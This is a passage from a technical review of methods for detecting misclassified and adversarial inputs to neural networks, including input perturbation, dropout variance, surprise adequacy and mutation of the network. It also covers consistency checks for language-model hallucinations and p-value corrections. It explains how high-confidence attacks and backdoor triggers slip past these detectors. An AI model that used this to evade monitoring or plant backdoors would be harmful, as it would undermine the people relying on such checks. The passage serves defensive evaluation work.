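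At the most sensitive setting, the detector flagged 69% of misclassified MNIST images and 3.6% of correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 89% and 2%, respectively. Its detection rate for attacks did not reliably predict its rate for natural errors. It caught 97% of the Carlini and Wagner attacks on MNIST but only 57% on CIFAR-10, even though it caught a larger share of the natural errors on CIFAR-10.

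The test is designed to limit each kind of mistake to 5%, but those limits are doubtful because the reported numbers of copies don't fit the formula. With the most sensitive MNIST setting, a digit whose label never changes would need more than 4,300 copies to pass, which is above the limit of 2,000. The correctly classified digits took an average of 132, so the test that Wang and colleagues ran must have stopped earlier than the formula allows. Even if the 5% limits held, they would apply only to whether $\kappa$ exceeds the threshold, and a model can misclassify an image whose $\kappa$ is zero.

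### Dropout variance and a density estimate

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Feinman and colleagues leave it on and run each image $T = 50$ times, each time with a different set of neurons missing. Their uncertainty score is the variance of the outputs:

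$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat y_i^{\top}\hat y_i - \bar y^{\top}\bar y$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the list of output probabilities in run $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average of these lists. Suppose three of four runs return (1, 0) and one returns (0, 1). The average is (0.75, 0.25), so $U = 1 - 0.625 = 0.375$. If all four runs return (0.6, 0.4), $U$ is zero, although the network is unsure every time. The score measures disagreement between runs, which isn't the same as low confidence. It relies on the assumption that errors occur where the training data left the network's answer poorly determined, so that the thinned networks answer differently.

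The same paper proposes another score, based on the activation trace $\phi(x)$ in the last hidden layer:

$$\hat K(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $t$, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. The detector uses $-\log \hat K$, so inputs in sparse regions get high scores.

This half of the method is almost exactly LSA. LSA averages the same bell-shaped hills instead of adding them, then takes the same negative logarithm. With the same layer, bandwidth and training images, the two scores differ only by a constant within each class. The main changes Kim and colleagues made in 2018 were to allow other layers, leave out neurons that hardly vary and use a matrix of bandwidths instead of a single number. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* also notes the similarity.

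Feinman and colleagues combine the two scores with logistic regression. Unlike feature squeezing, the combined detector must be trained on examples of attacks. Its overall AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The normal group included images with random noise of about the same size as the attacks, so a detector that reacted to any disturbance would do badly.

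### An error that never changes

Suppose a network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, and every squeezed copy, noisy copy and run with dropout gives exactly the same output. The squeezing distance, $\kappa$ and $U$ are all zero. These methods would rank this input among the safest in the test set, and more runs would only make the result look more certain. The density estimate could still flag the input, because it depends on where the trace lies, not on whether the output changes.

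One of the attacks in Feinman and colleagues' experiment comes close to this case. They used two versions of the basic iterative method, which changes an image in many small steps. Version A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Version B keeps going, so the image ends up deep inside the wrong class. They compared each attacked CIFAR-10 image with its original:

| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell |
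|---|---|---|
| Version A | 83.4% of images | 76.4% of images |
| Version B | 4.0% of images | 98.8% of images |

After version B, the runs with dropout nearly always agreed more closely than they had on the original image. A detector that flagged high uncertainty would therefore do worse than chance, while the density estimate worked almost every time. This agrees with the 2023 evaluation of surprise adequacy, in which LSA detected version B almost perfectly but did little better than chance on version A. The difference was smaller on MNIST, where version B raised the uncertainty of 60.7% of images and lowered the density of 90.5%.

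Version B is a favourable case for density, though, because nothing in the attack keeps the trace close to the training data. A natural error can be stable and also have a trace close to that data.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) describes errors on retinal scans that may be of this kind. Kalita and Singh applied six mild alterations to each scan, such as blurring, a little noise and slightly higher contrast. One network classified only 62.9% of the scans correctly, but its label stayed the same under 91.3% of the alterations. It recognised 12% of the scans that showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), and its errors on them were as stable as its other predictions.

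Part of the cause was that the mix of classes differed between the training and test data. Drusen scans made up only 8% of the training data, so the networks learned to predict drusen rarely, but a quarter of the test scans showed drusen. When Kalita and Singh corrected the outputs for this difference, the average share of drusen scans that the networks recognised rose from 14% to 53%. Surprise adequacy might well miss such errors too. If a network also misclassifies most of the drusen scans in its training data, and the traces are sorted by predicted class, a new drusen scan will resemble many of the traces it is compared with.

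### What stability adds to confidence

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts these scores into probabilities. The margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the two highest logits. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the label only if

$$\gamma(x) \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the logits and the bars again stand for straight-line length. For example, take an image with a logit of 6 for "4" and 3 for "9", so that the margin is 3. If blurring lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$. That is less than 3, and the label stays "4".

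Whether the label changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the alteration moves the logits. A single run gives the margin, so extra runs can help only if, among images with similar margins, the logits of misclassified images move differently from those of correctly classified ones. On clean images, within groups of similar margin, the size of the movement barely separated misclassified images from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 0.515.

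Unsurprisingly, then, plain confidence was better at finding natural errors. Across 16 networks (four designs on each of four datasets), the highest output probability had an average AUROC of 0.876. Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which combines label changes with changes in confidence, reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The share of alterations that kept the label reached only 0.700. This may slightly understate how well label counting works, because six alterations allow only seven different scores and so produce many ties. Wang and colleagues' count over many noisy copies is much finer. But the result for similar margins isn't affected by ties, and it supports the same conclusion.

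Extra runs did help when Kalita and Singh averaged the outputs instead of measuring how much they differed. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the confidence from a single run.

Measuring stability is more useful when something has made the network falsely confident. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the change in output after blurring detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the answer changes, the noise probably caused it. Feature squeezing relies on the same reasoning. But choosing to blur the images requires knowing that noise is the problem. Over all 19 kinds of corruption tested, the consistency score (0.828) did slightly worse than confidence (0.835).

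Attacks mislead confidence even more. Kalita and Singh used a variant of the basic iterative method that starts from a random point near the image, and limited the change in each pixel to 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They also included two scores that use activation traces. The Mahalanobis score is closely related to MDSA, and trace movement is the distance that an input's trace moves under the six alterations. The AUROC values for separating attacked images from clean ones were:

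| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Trace movement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

As the attack gets stronger, the consistency score gets worse and the Mahalanobis score gets better. This is the same pattern as with version B, since a stronger attack pushes the image deeper into the wrong class but further from the training data. Trace movement did best at every strength, so repeated runs and activation distance seem to work better together than alone. Later work, including Kalita and Singh's, found that repeated-run detectors are much weaker against attackers who know about them.

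### Repeated answers from language models

A language model's output is usually partly random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) covers SelfCheckGPT, which treats disagreement between these answers as a sign of error, and SAC3, which also rephrases the question and queries other models.

Errors that recur in every answer are also a problem here. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. They tested semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the recurring ones.

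That drop is almost inevitable, because the recurring errors are by definition the ones without any spread. More worryingly, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many recurring ones, or even slightly more. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better on the recurring errors, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Unlike surprise adequacy, these classifiers need labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

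Confident errors are often stable too. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of them persisted across ten new samples. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The entropy of the model's output probabilities was a better signal, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

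Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if a model's four wrong answers to a question are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

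Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Agreement is therefore a less reliable warning on questions a reasoning model gets wrong. But there are fewer such questions, as the average share of problems on which under half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. In the mathematics test, majority voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

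Perturbing the model may reveal more than sampling it repeatedly. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses gradients to measure how sensitive a model is to small changes in the numerical encoding of its input. On trivia questions, this measure detected stubborn errors by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.803 for dropout. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for repeated sampling, which come from different models and different selections of errors.

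## Mutating the network and counting label changes

Engineers can also alter the network instead of the input. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) make hundreds of slightly altered copies of a trained network, called mutants, and count how many label an input differently from the original. The team includes all four people who wrote the paper on noisy image copies, and the score has the same form as $\kappa$, with mutants in place of the image copies. Dropout also changes the network, but only for a single run. A mutant's weights stay changed, so engineers can store a set of mutants and reuse it for every input.

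Mutation testing comes from ordinary software testing, where testers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests expose them. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), the tools DeepMutation and MuNN independently extended it to trained networks in 2018. DeepMutation uses the altered networks, called mutants, to judge test sets, whereas Wang and colleagues use them to judge a single input.

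### Four mutation operators

Wang and colleagues use four of DeepMutation's eight operators for trained networks, because the remaining four don't fit the architectures they tested. The mutation rate is the share of weights changed for Gaussian fuzzing and the share of neurons changed for the other three.

The table shows each operator applied to an invented neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3, so its weighted sum is 0.7.

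| Operator | What it does | New weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Replaces chosen weights with random draws from a bell curve that has the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights | 0.1, if 0.5 becomes 0.2 |
| Weight shuffling | Rearranges a neuron's weights among its inputs | −0.1 |
| Neuron switch | Exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer | 0.6, if the other neuron's weights are 0.1 and 0.4 |
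| Neuron activation inverse | Multiplies all of a neuron's weights by −1 | −0.7 |

Many networks replace negative sums with zero. In these networks, activation inverse turns off a neuron that would have been active for the input and turns on one that would have been inactive. Neuron switch has an effect only because the neurons' outgoing connections stay in place. If the connections moved too, the network would still compute the same function.

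Mutation changes only a small number of neurons. LeNet, the small network used for MNIST, has 236 neurons, so a mutation rate of 5% changes 12 of them. GoogLeNet, the larger network used for CIFAR-10, has 7,914 neurons, so a rate of 0.5% changes 40.

Some mutations still do serious damage, so Wang and colleagues keep a mutant only if its accuracy on the test data is at least 90% of the original's. The original LeNet classifies 98.3% of the test digits correctly, so its mutants must reach about 88.5%. A mutant that barely reaches this threshold has changed the label of 10 to 12% of the digits that the original got right. The rule therefore limits how often correctly classified digits can change label on average, but not how often misclassified ones can. But the rule alone can't explain a large gap in how often the two groups change label, because mutations unrelated to correctness would change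 both about equally often.

### The label change rate

For an input $x$, an original network $f$ and a set of mutants $F$, the label change rate is

$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

If 160 of 500 mutants give an input a different label than the original network does, the label change rate is 0.32. Computing this rate doesn't require the input's true label or any training data.

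Wang and colleagues made 500 mutants for each operator and mutation rate. They measured 1,000 correctly classified test images per dataset, up to 1,000 images from each of five attacks, and the images that the networks misclassified without any attack (171 from MNIST and 951 from CIFAR-10). Two of the attacks are new here. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the black-box attack uses a substitute network because the attacker can see only the real network's outputs. With activation inverse, at rates of 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for CIFAR-10, the average label change rates were:

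| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.88% | 5.05% |
| Naturally misclassified | 32.53% | 32.18% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 54.54% | 27.87% |
| Saliency map attack | 59.07% | 47.75% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 27.73% | 33.95% |
| Black-box attack | 53.97% | 21.66% |
| DeepFool | 50.30% | 47.70% |

Naturally misclassified digits changed label about eight times as often as correctly classified ones. With a mutation rate of 1%, both groups changed label less often (14.58% and 1.28%), but the ratio rose to about 11. In the experiment with noisy copies, smaller changes also gave a higher ratio between the groups.

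A high ratio doesn't guarantee good detection. On MNIST, neuron switch had the highest ratio of the four operators at every mutation rate, yet the lowest AUROC for natural errors, at 0.961 compared with 0.973 for Gaussian fuzzing. This is likely because neuron switch changes so few labels that some errors have a label change rate of zero, as most correctly classified digits do.

### The boundary explanation

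Wang and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. Each mutation shifts the decision boundary a little. An attacker who wants to change an image as little as possible stops just past the boundary, so a small shift is often enough to put the image back on the correct side. They suggest that naturally misclassified images also tend to lie near the boundary.

Suppose mutations shift the boundary by a random distance with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. An input 0.2 units past the boundary then changes label in 42% of mutants. At 1 unit, the share is 16%, and at 3 units it is 0.1%.

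The calculation is the same on both sides of the boundary, so a correctly classified input 0.2 units away also has a rate of 42%. If this explanation is right, the label change rate measures how close an input is to the boundary, and it finds errors only to the extent that they lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified inputs do. Measuring closeness is useful for someone who also wants to find near-errors, which Ouyang and colleagues count as corner cases.

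The results fit this explanation only partly. The fast gradient sign method doesn't minimise its changes, and here it altered MNIST pixels by up to 35% of the brightness range. The Carlini and Wagner attack does minimise them, so its images should lie closer to the boundary and change label more often. They changed label more often on CIFAR-10, but only about half as often as the fast gradient sign images on MNIST. This may be because the boundary moves further in some places than in others. A heavily altered digit may lie in a region without training data, where training hasn't fixed the boundary firmly and a small change in the weights can move it a long way.

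### The sequential test

Running all 500 mutants is wasteful if the first few dozen already settle the matter. Wang and colleagues therefore use the same kind of sequential test as for noisy copies, now adding one mutant at a time. Its full name is the sequential probability ratio test, and it chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: \varsigma(x) > \varsigma_h \qquad\qquad H_1: \varsigma(x) \leq \varsigma_h$$

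$H_0$ means that the input is suspicious, and $H_1$ means that it is normal. The threshold $\varsigma_h$ comes from the label change rates of correctly classified images, because nobody knows in advance what rate a new attack will produce. After $n$ mutants, of which $z$ changed the label, the test computes

$$pr = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

The rate $p_1$ is slightly below the threshold, at $\varsigma_h - \delta$, and $p_0$ is slightly above it, at $\varsigma_h + \delta$. The ratio divides the likelihood of the observed changes at $p_1$ by their likelihood at $p_0$, so a low ratio is suspicious. The range between $p_1$ and $p_0$ is the indifference region, where the true rate is so close to the threshold that either verdict is acceptable. A wider region makes the test faster but less precise.

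The test stops and raises an alarm when $pr \leq \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and it stops and accepts the input as normal when $pr \geq (1-\beta)/\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of rejecting $H_0$ when it is true, and $\beta$ is the permitted probability of rejecting $H_1$ when it is true. Wang and colleagues set both to 0.05, so the limits are 1/19 and 19.

For activation inverse on MNIST, the average rate of correctly classified digits was 3.88%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.53 percentage points. The most sensitive setting uses the upper end of this interval, 4.41%, as the threshold, and a tenth of that, 0.44 points, as $\delta$. This gives $p_1 = 3.97\%$ and $p_0 = 4.85\%$. The ratio starts at 1, and each mutant multiplies it by one of two numbers:

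- If the label changes, the factor is $p_1/p_0 \approx 0.818$.
- If the label stays the same, the factor is $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0) \approx 1.0093$.

An input whose label always changes needs $\ln 19/0.2007 \approx 14.7$ steps to reach the lower limit, so the test flags it after 15 mutants. An input whose label never changes needs $\ln 19/0.00923 \approx 319.1$ steps to reach the upper limit, so it passes after 320. One label change counts as much as almost 22 unchanged labels because changes are rare under both hypotheses. After 40 mutants with three changes, the ratio is about 0.77 and the test continues. A digit whose label changes for 32.53% of mutants, the average rate for misclassified digits, would typically need about 50 mutants. A digit with a rate very close to the threshold could need several thousand.

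The program probably didn't follow the formula exactly. The printed pseudocode recalculates the ratio only after a label change, so an input whose label never changed could never pass, which is presumably a slip. But the formula also requires an impractical number of mutants for some operators. With neuron switch on MNIST, the normal rate is so low that a digit whose label never changes would need about 1,170 mutants to pass, and Wang and colleagues had made 500 per setting.

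### Detection and false alarms

The detector gave these results at its most sensitive threshold setting. The "detected" columns average over the attacks and the natural errors. The black-box attack is missing for CIFAR-10 because the substitute network was too inaccurate.

| Operator | MNIST, detected | MNIST, normal inputs passed | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, normal inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
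| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 92.9% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 94.7% | 56.6% | 84.6% |
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 74.0% |

Activation inverse detected the most, but it also wrongly flagged 10.3% of normal inputs on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. These rates are far above the 5% error bounds because the bounds apply only to deciding whether an input's label change rate exceeds the threshold, and many normal inputs have rates that do. The interval of ±0.53 points describes the uncertainty in the average rate. With 1,000 digits, it implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between individual digits, so a threshold half a point above the average is bound to flag many of them.

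In ordinary use, most alarms would be false. On the full MNIST test set, a false alarm rate of 10.3% means about 1,000 wrongly flagged digits. Even if the detector caught all 171 errors, about six alarms in seven would be false. Raising the threshold to two or three times the normal rate reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks and errors. Wang and colleagues recommend a low threshold where safety matters most.

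### Comparison with earlier detectors

Wang and colleagues compare their AUROC values with two baselines: the combination of density and dropout variance by Feinman and colleagues, and label changes under input noise. Surprise adequacy was not among the baselines. Part of the comparison reads:

| Inputs to detect | Density and dropout | Input noise | Activation inverse | Gaussian fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
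| MNIST, fast gradient sign method | 0.906 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| MNIST, natural errors | – | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 0.722 | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.926 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box attack | – | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10, natural errors | – | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.915 |

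The figures for density and dropout were almost certainly copied from Feinman and colleagues, because all six in the full comparison match their published values to the last digit. The figures therefore come from other networks, and the one for CIFAR-10 was only 82.6% accurate, compared with 90.5% for GoogLeNet. Feinman and colleagues also used a different version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which limits the number of changed pixels instead of the total size of the change. Their normal group included noisy images, which makes detection harder, but their detector learned from examples of attacks. Under these conditions, a difference of 0.004, as on the CIFAR-10 images from the Carlini and Wagner attack, is not meaningful.

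The source of the input noise figures is less clear. The earlier paper by Wang and colleagues describes the method but gives no AUROC values, so the team probably reran the method for this comparison. If so, the input noise column is the fairer test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that mutation beats both baselines in more than half of the cases. It wins six of the ten rows with baseline figures, but only if we count the best of the four operators in each row. Someone using the detector has to choose one operator in advance. Activation inverse alone wins five rows, and Gaussian fuzzing wins four. On natural errors, changing the network worked about as well as changing the input, since these two operators differ from input noise by at most 0.004.

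### A separate test on natural errors

Wu, Michel and Briot (2019), in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, tested the label change rate on natural errors only. They used a different network for CIFAR-10 and a larger one, InceptionV3, for two subsets of ImageNet. They mutated each network with activation inverse at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2%, and made 100 mutants per network because the AUROC levelled off at around 100.

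Their own method uses the network's internal activity. It splits the logit of the predicted class into the contributions of the last convolutional layer's feature maps (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern), and a small classifier learns which patterns of contributions go with errors. Unlike surprise adequacy, it needs examples of both right and wrong predictions. The AUROC values on validation images were:

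| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Label change rate | Internal contributions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98.1% | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 90.9% | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.946 |

The internal contributions did better each time, and adding the label change rate improved the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.013. The label change rate worked best on the most accurate network, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. The results also count against Ouyang and colleagues' argument that small mutations can hardly find corner cases in networks with millions of parameters, because altering 0.2% of InceptionV3, a network of that size, was enough to find them.

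Neither experiment included a confidence baseline. This is a serious gap, because output probabilities also indicate how close an input is to the boundary, and computing them takes only one run.

### Errors far from any boundary

If the boundary explanation is right, mutation should fail to flag an input that the network gets wrong with great confidence. Wu and colleagues show a natural example, a photograph of an orange that InceptionV3 labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 0.991. The gap between the two highest logits must then be at least $\ln(0.991/0.009) \approx 4.7$. Kalita and Singh's inequality holds for any change in the logits, so a mutant can change this label only if it moves the logits by a distance of at least $4.7/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.3$. A correct prediction with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a gap of about 0.4 and could change if the logits move by 0.3. If mutations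 move both sets of logits by similar amounts, the correct prediction will look far more suspicious than the orange. Wu and colleagues don't report the orange's label change rate, so this remains a prediction.

In the invented example with shifting boundaries, a misclassified input 3 units past the boundary gets a different label from about 0.1% of mutants. The sequential test would accept it as normal after about 330 mutants. This would not count as a mistake under the test's error bounds, because the input's label-change rate is below the threshold.

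Backdoor attacks produce such errors on purpose. The attacker tampers with the network itself, usually through its training data, so that any image with a certain mark, such as a small sticker, gets a label the attacker chose. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that marked images usually end up far from the boundary because one mark has to work on every image. Their labels stay the same under mutations that change the labels of ordinary images, so the usual detector would rate them among the safest inputs.

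Jin and colleagues respond by reversing the hypotheses. They mutate the network so heavily that most ordinary images change label, and flag the images that keep theirs. Their full procedure first uses light mutation to look for adversarial images, then heavy mutation to look for backdoor images. Heavy mutation works here because a backdoor makes an image's label more stable than a normal image's. It wouldn't help find a natural error that is as stable as a correct answer.

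Attackers can also make ordinary adversarial inputs more stable. *DNNShield* gives an example in which aiming the attack for high confidence raised an image's highest logit from about 4 to 12 standard deviations above the average, while the change to the image remained invisible.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tried this on text classifiers in *ADDMU*. Standard attacks on text replace words or letters until the label changes. Yin and colleagues let the attacks continue until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on one dataset). They tested two existing detectors based on activations. One estimates density, like LSA, and the other compares distances to the nearest training examples of each class, somewhat like DSA.

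Their description of both detectors as worse than random guessing on these inputs is misleading, because it compares F1 scores at different false alarm rates. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Guessing scores 50% if it flags half of all inputs, while the density detector scored 31 to 48% when allowed to flag only 10% of normal inputs. At that false alarm rate, those scores mean that it caught 20 to 35% of the attacks, while random guessing would catch 10%. The detector's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.85, so it is weak but better than guessing.

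Yin and colleagues' method combines dropout variance with the network's outputs on copies of the text in which some words are hidden. On the confident attacks, it kept more than 90% of its performance and sometimes improved. Random changes to a network can therefore still help to reveal errors with a high output probability. In Feinman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, version B of the iterative attack usually lowered dropout variance on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the attack didn't stop at a set probability.

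### How stable the mutants are

The label change rate also depends on which mutants engineers happen to make. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, to make two mutants of the same MNIST network, both with activation inverse. The mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

They then made 20 mutants with each operator and measured the disagreement rate, which is the share of training inputs that some of the 20 classify correctly and others don't. They did this once with 20 mutants of a single network, and once with one mutant from each of 20 networks that they had trained separately with the same code. On MNIST, the disagreement rates were:

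| Operator | 20 mutants of one network | One mutant from each of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 0.28% | 1.11% |
| Weight shuffling | 67.11% | 77.11% |
| Neuron switch | 79.33% | 61.86% |
| Activation inverse | 99.97% | 96.67% |
| Layer removal | 0.00% | 0.99% |

These figures don't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' detector, because it uses low mutation rates and discards inaccurate mutants, whereas Kim and colleagues used the tool's default settings. The detector also needs some disagreement among mutants, since otherwise every label change rate would be 0 or 1. But if nearly every training input changes label in some mutants, the rate is unlikely to separate errors from correct answers. Activation inverse, the best operator in the detection experiment, evidently also needs the 90% rule most.

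Gaussian fuzzing looks very gentle here, partly because the name covers two different operations. DeepMutation++ multiplies each chosen weight by a random factor close to 1, while Wang and colleagues replace the weight with a new random value. Results for one version may not apply to the other.

In this network, layer removal can only remove dropout layers, which do nothing after training, so the 0.99% disagreement in the bottom row must come from differences between the 20 training runs. That is more than three times the disagreement that Gaussian fuzzing caused among mutants of one network, so gentle mutation may miss much of the uncertainty that retraining would reveal. Wang and colleagues used one trained network per dataset, and it is unknown how much their results would change with another training run.

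Kim and colleagues also asked how many mutants are needed for a stable estimate of average accuracy. They required the relative standard error, $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt{N})$, to be below 5%, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy over $N$ mutants. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, this takes about 100 mutants. In a later comparison, activation inverse needed 46 mutants on average for MNIST and Gaussian fuzzing needed 20, the minimum. For a network that predicts steering angles, many operators still gave unstable estimates after 100 mutants.

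To get more stable mutants, Kim and colleagues introduced two operators that only weaken connections. The weight inhibitor multiplies a random selection of weights by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and the neuron inhibitor does the same to the outgoing weights of chosen neurons. Neither can reverse a weight's sign, unlike activation inverse, which always does. MuFF then searches for a value of $\lambda$ just large enough to cause a clear loss of accuracy on the training data. It tries a smaller value if a mutant is unstable or the loss is already clear, and a larger one otherwise. For the steering network, the two operators needed only 21 and 29 mutants on average. On MNIST, their disagreement rates were slightly higher than that of Gaussian fuzzing. Kim and colleagues designed these operators for judging test sets and didn't try them as detectors, but finer control over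 the size of a mutation could plausibly help with detection too.

Retrained mutants also need repeated runs, because training is random. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, note that a single run can't reliably establish whether a test input exposes a mutant, so they train each mutant several times and record the share of runs in which the original network classifies the input correctly and the mutant doesn't. This share resembles a label change rate, but it requires the true label.

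Steadier mutants aren't necessarily realistic. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) compared mutants with real programming faults in 12 small networks. Their similarity score is 1 if a mutant and a real fault cause errors on the same inputs equally often, and 0 if the errors don't overlap. DeepMutation++ had a median score of 0.058, lower than random weight changes (0.117), mutants retrained with deliberately faulty code or data (0.130) and their own tool (0.181). The random changes matched the tool's predictions in size. Low realism is a problem when mutants stand in for real faults, but it probably matters less for the label change rate, which only requires mutations to change wrong answers more often than right ones.

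## Combining several hypothesis tests on one input

A surprise score, a label change rate and a squeezing distance measure different things, and a surprise score also varies with the layer it comes from. Engineers who use several scores on one input need a rule for combining them into one decision. Multiple hypothesis testing, which is what statisticians mean by "multiple testing", provides such rules and limits how often a normal input raises a false alarm. The sequential test on mutants keeps collecting evidence about a single hypothesis, so it isn't an example of multiple hypothesis testing.

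### From a score to a p-value

A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to reject. For most of the detectors below, the assumption is that the input comes from the same distribution as normal data. A p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A detector that rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore flags at most 5% of normal inputs. The chance that a given input is normal also depends on how common abnormal inputs are, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the input has a 3% chance of being normal.

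An exact p-value requires the true distribution of scores for normal inputs, which nobody knows. A conformal p-value replaces it with a calibration set, a sample of normal inputs that engineers keep out of training:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq s(x)}{n+1}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the new input and $n$ is the size of the calibration set. If 14 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is 15/1000, or 0.015. This is a valid p-value because a normal image is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1.5% chance of landing in the top 15. The formula can be used with any score, including LSA and DSA, and puts scores with unrelated units on the same scale.

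*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, generalises this p-value by weighting the calibration examples. It also restates the conditions for the standard version. The calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the score must be trained without the calibration set. Surprise adequacy therefore cannot be calibrated on the training images. Each training image is its own nearest neighbour, so its DSA would be zero and every new image would look abnormal by comparison.

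Even with a proper calibration set, the 5% limit holds only on average over all the sets that engineers might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how the actual false alarm rate is distributed across these sets. With 999 calibration images, the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 99 images, the standard deviation is 2.2 points, so a rate of 8% would not be unusual.

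### Five layers, one input

False alarms accumulate if a detector computes a p-value in each layer and flags the input when any of them is 0.05 or less. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li et al., 2024) gives the false alarm rate as $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ for $m$ independent layers, each tested at threshold $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rate is 22.6% for five layers and 92% for 50.

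The usual corrections lower the limits. The table applies three of them to an input whose layers have the invented p-values 0.015, 0.018, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. Each correction flags the input if at least one p-value is at or below the limit in its row.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
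| 2 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
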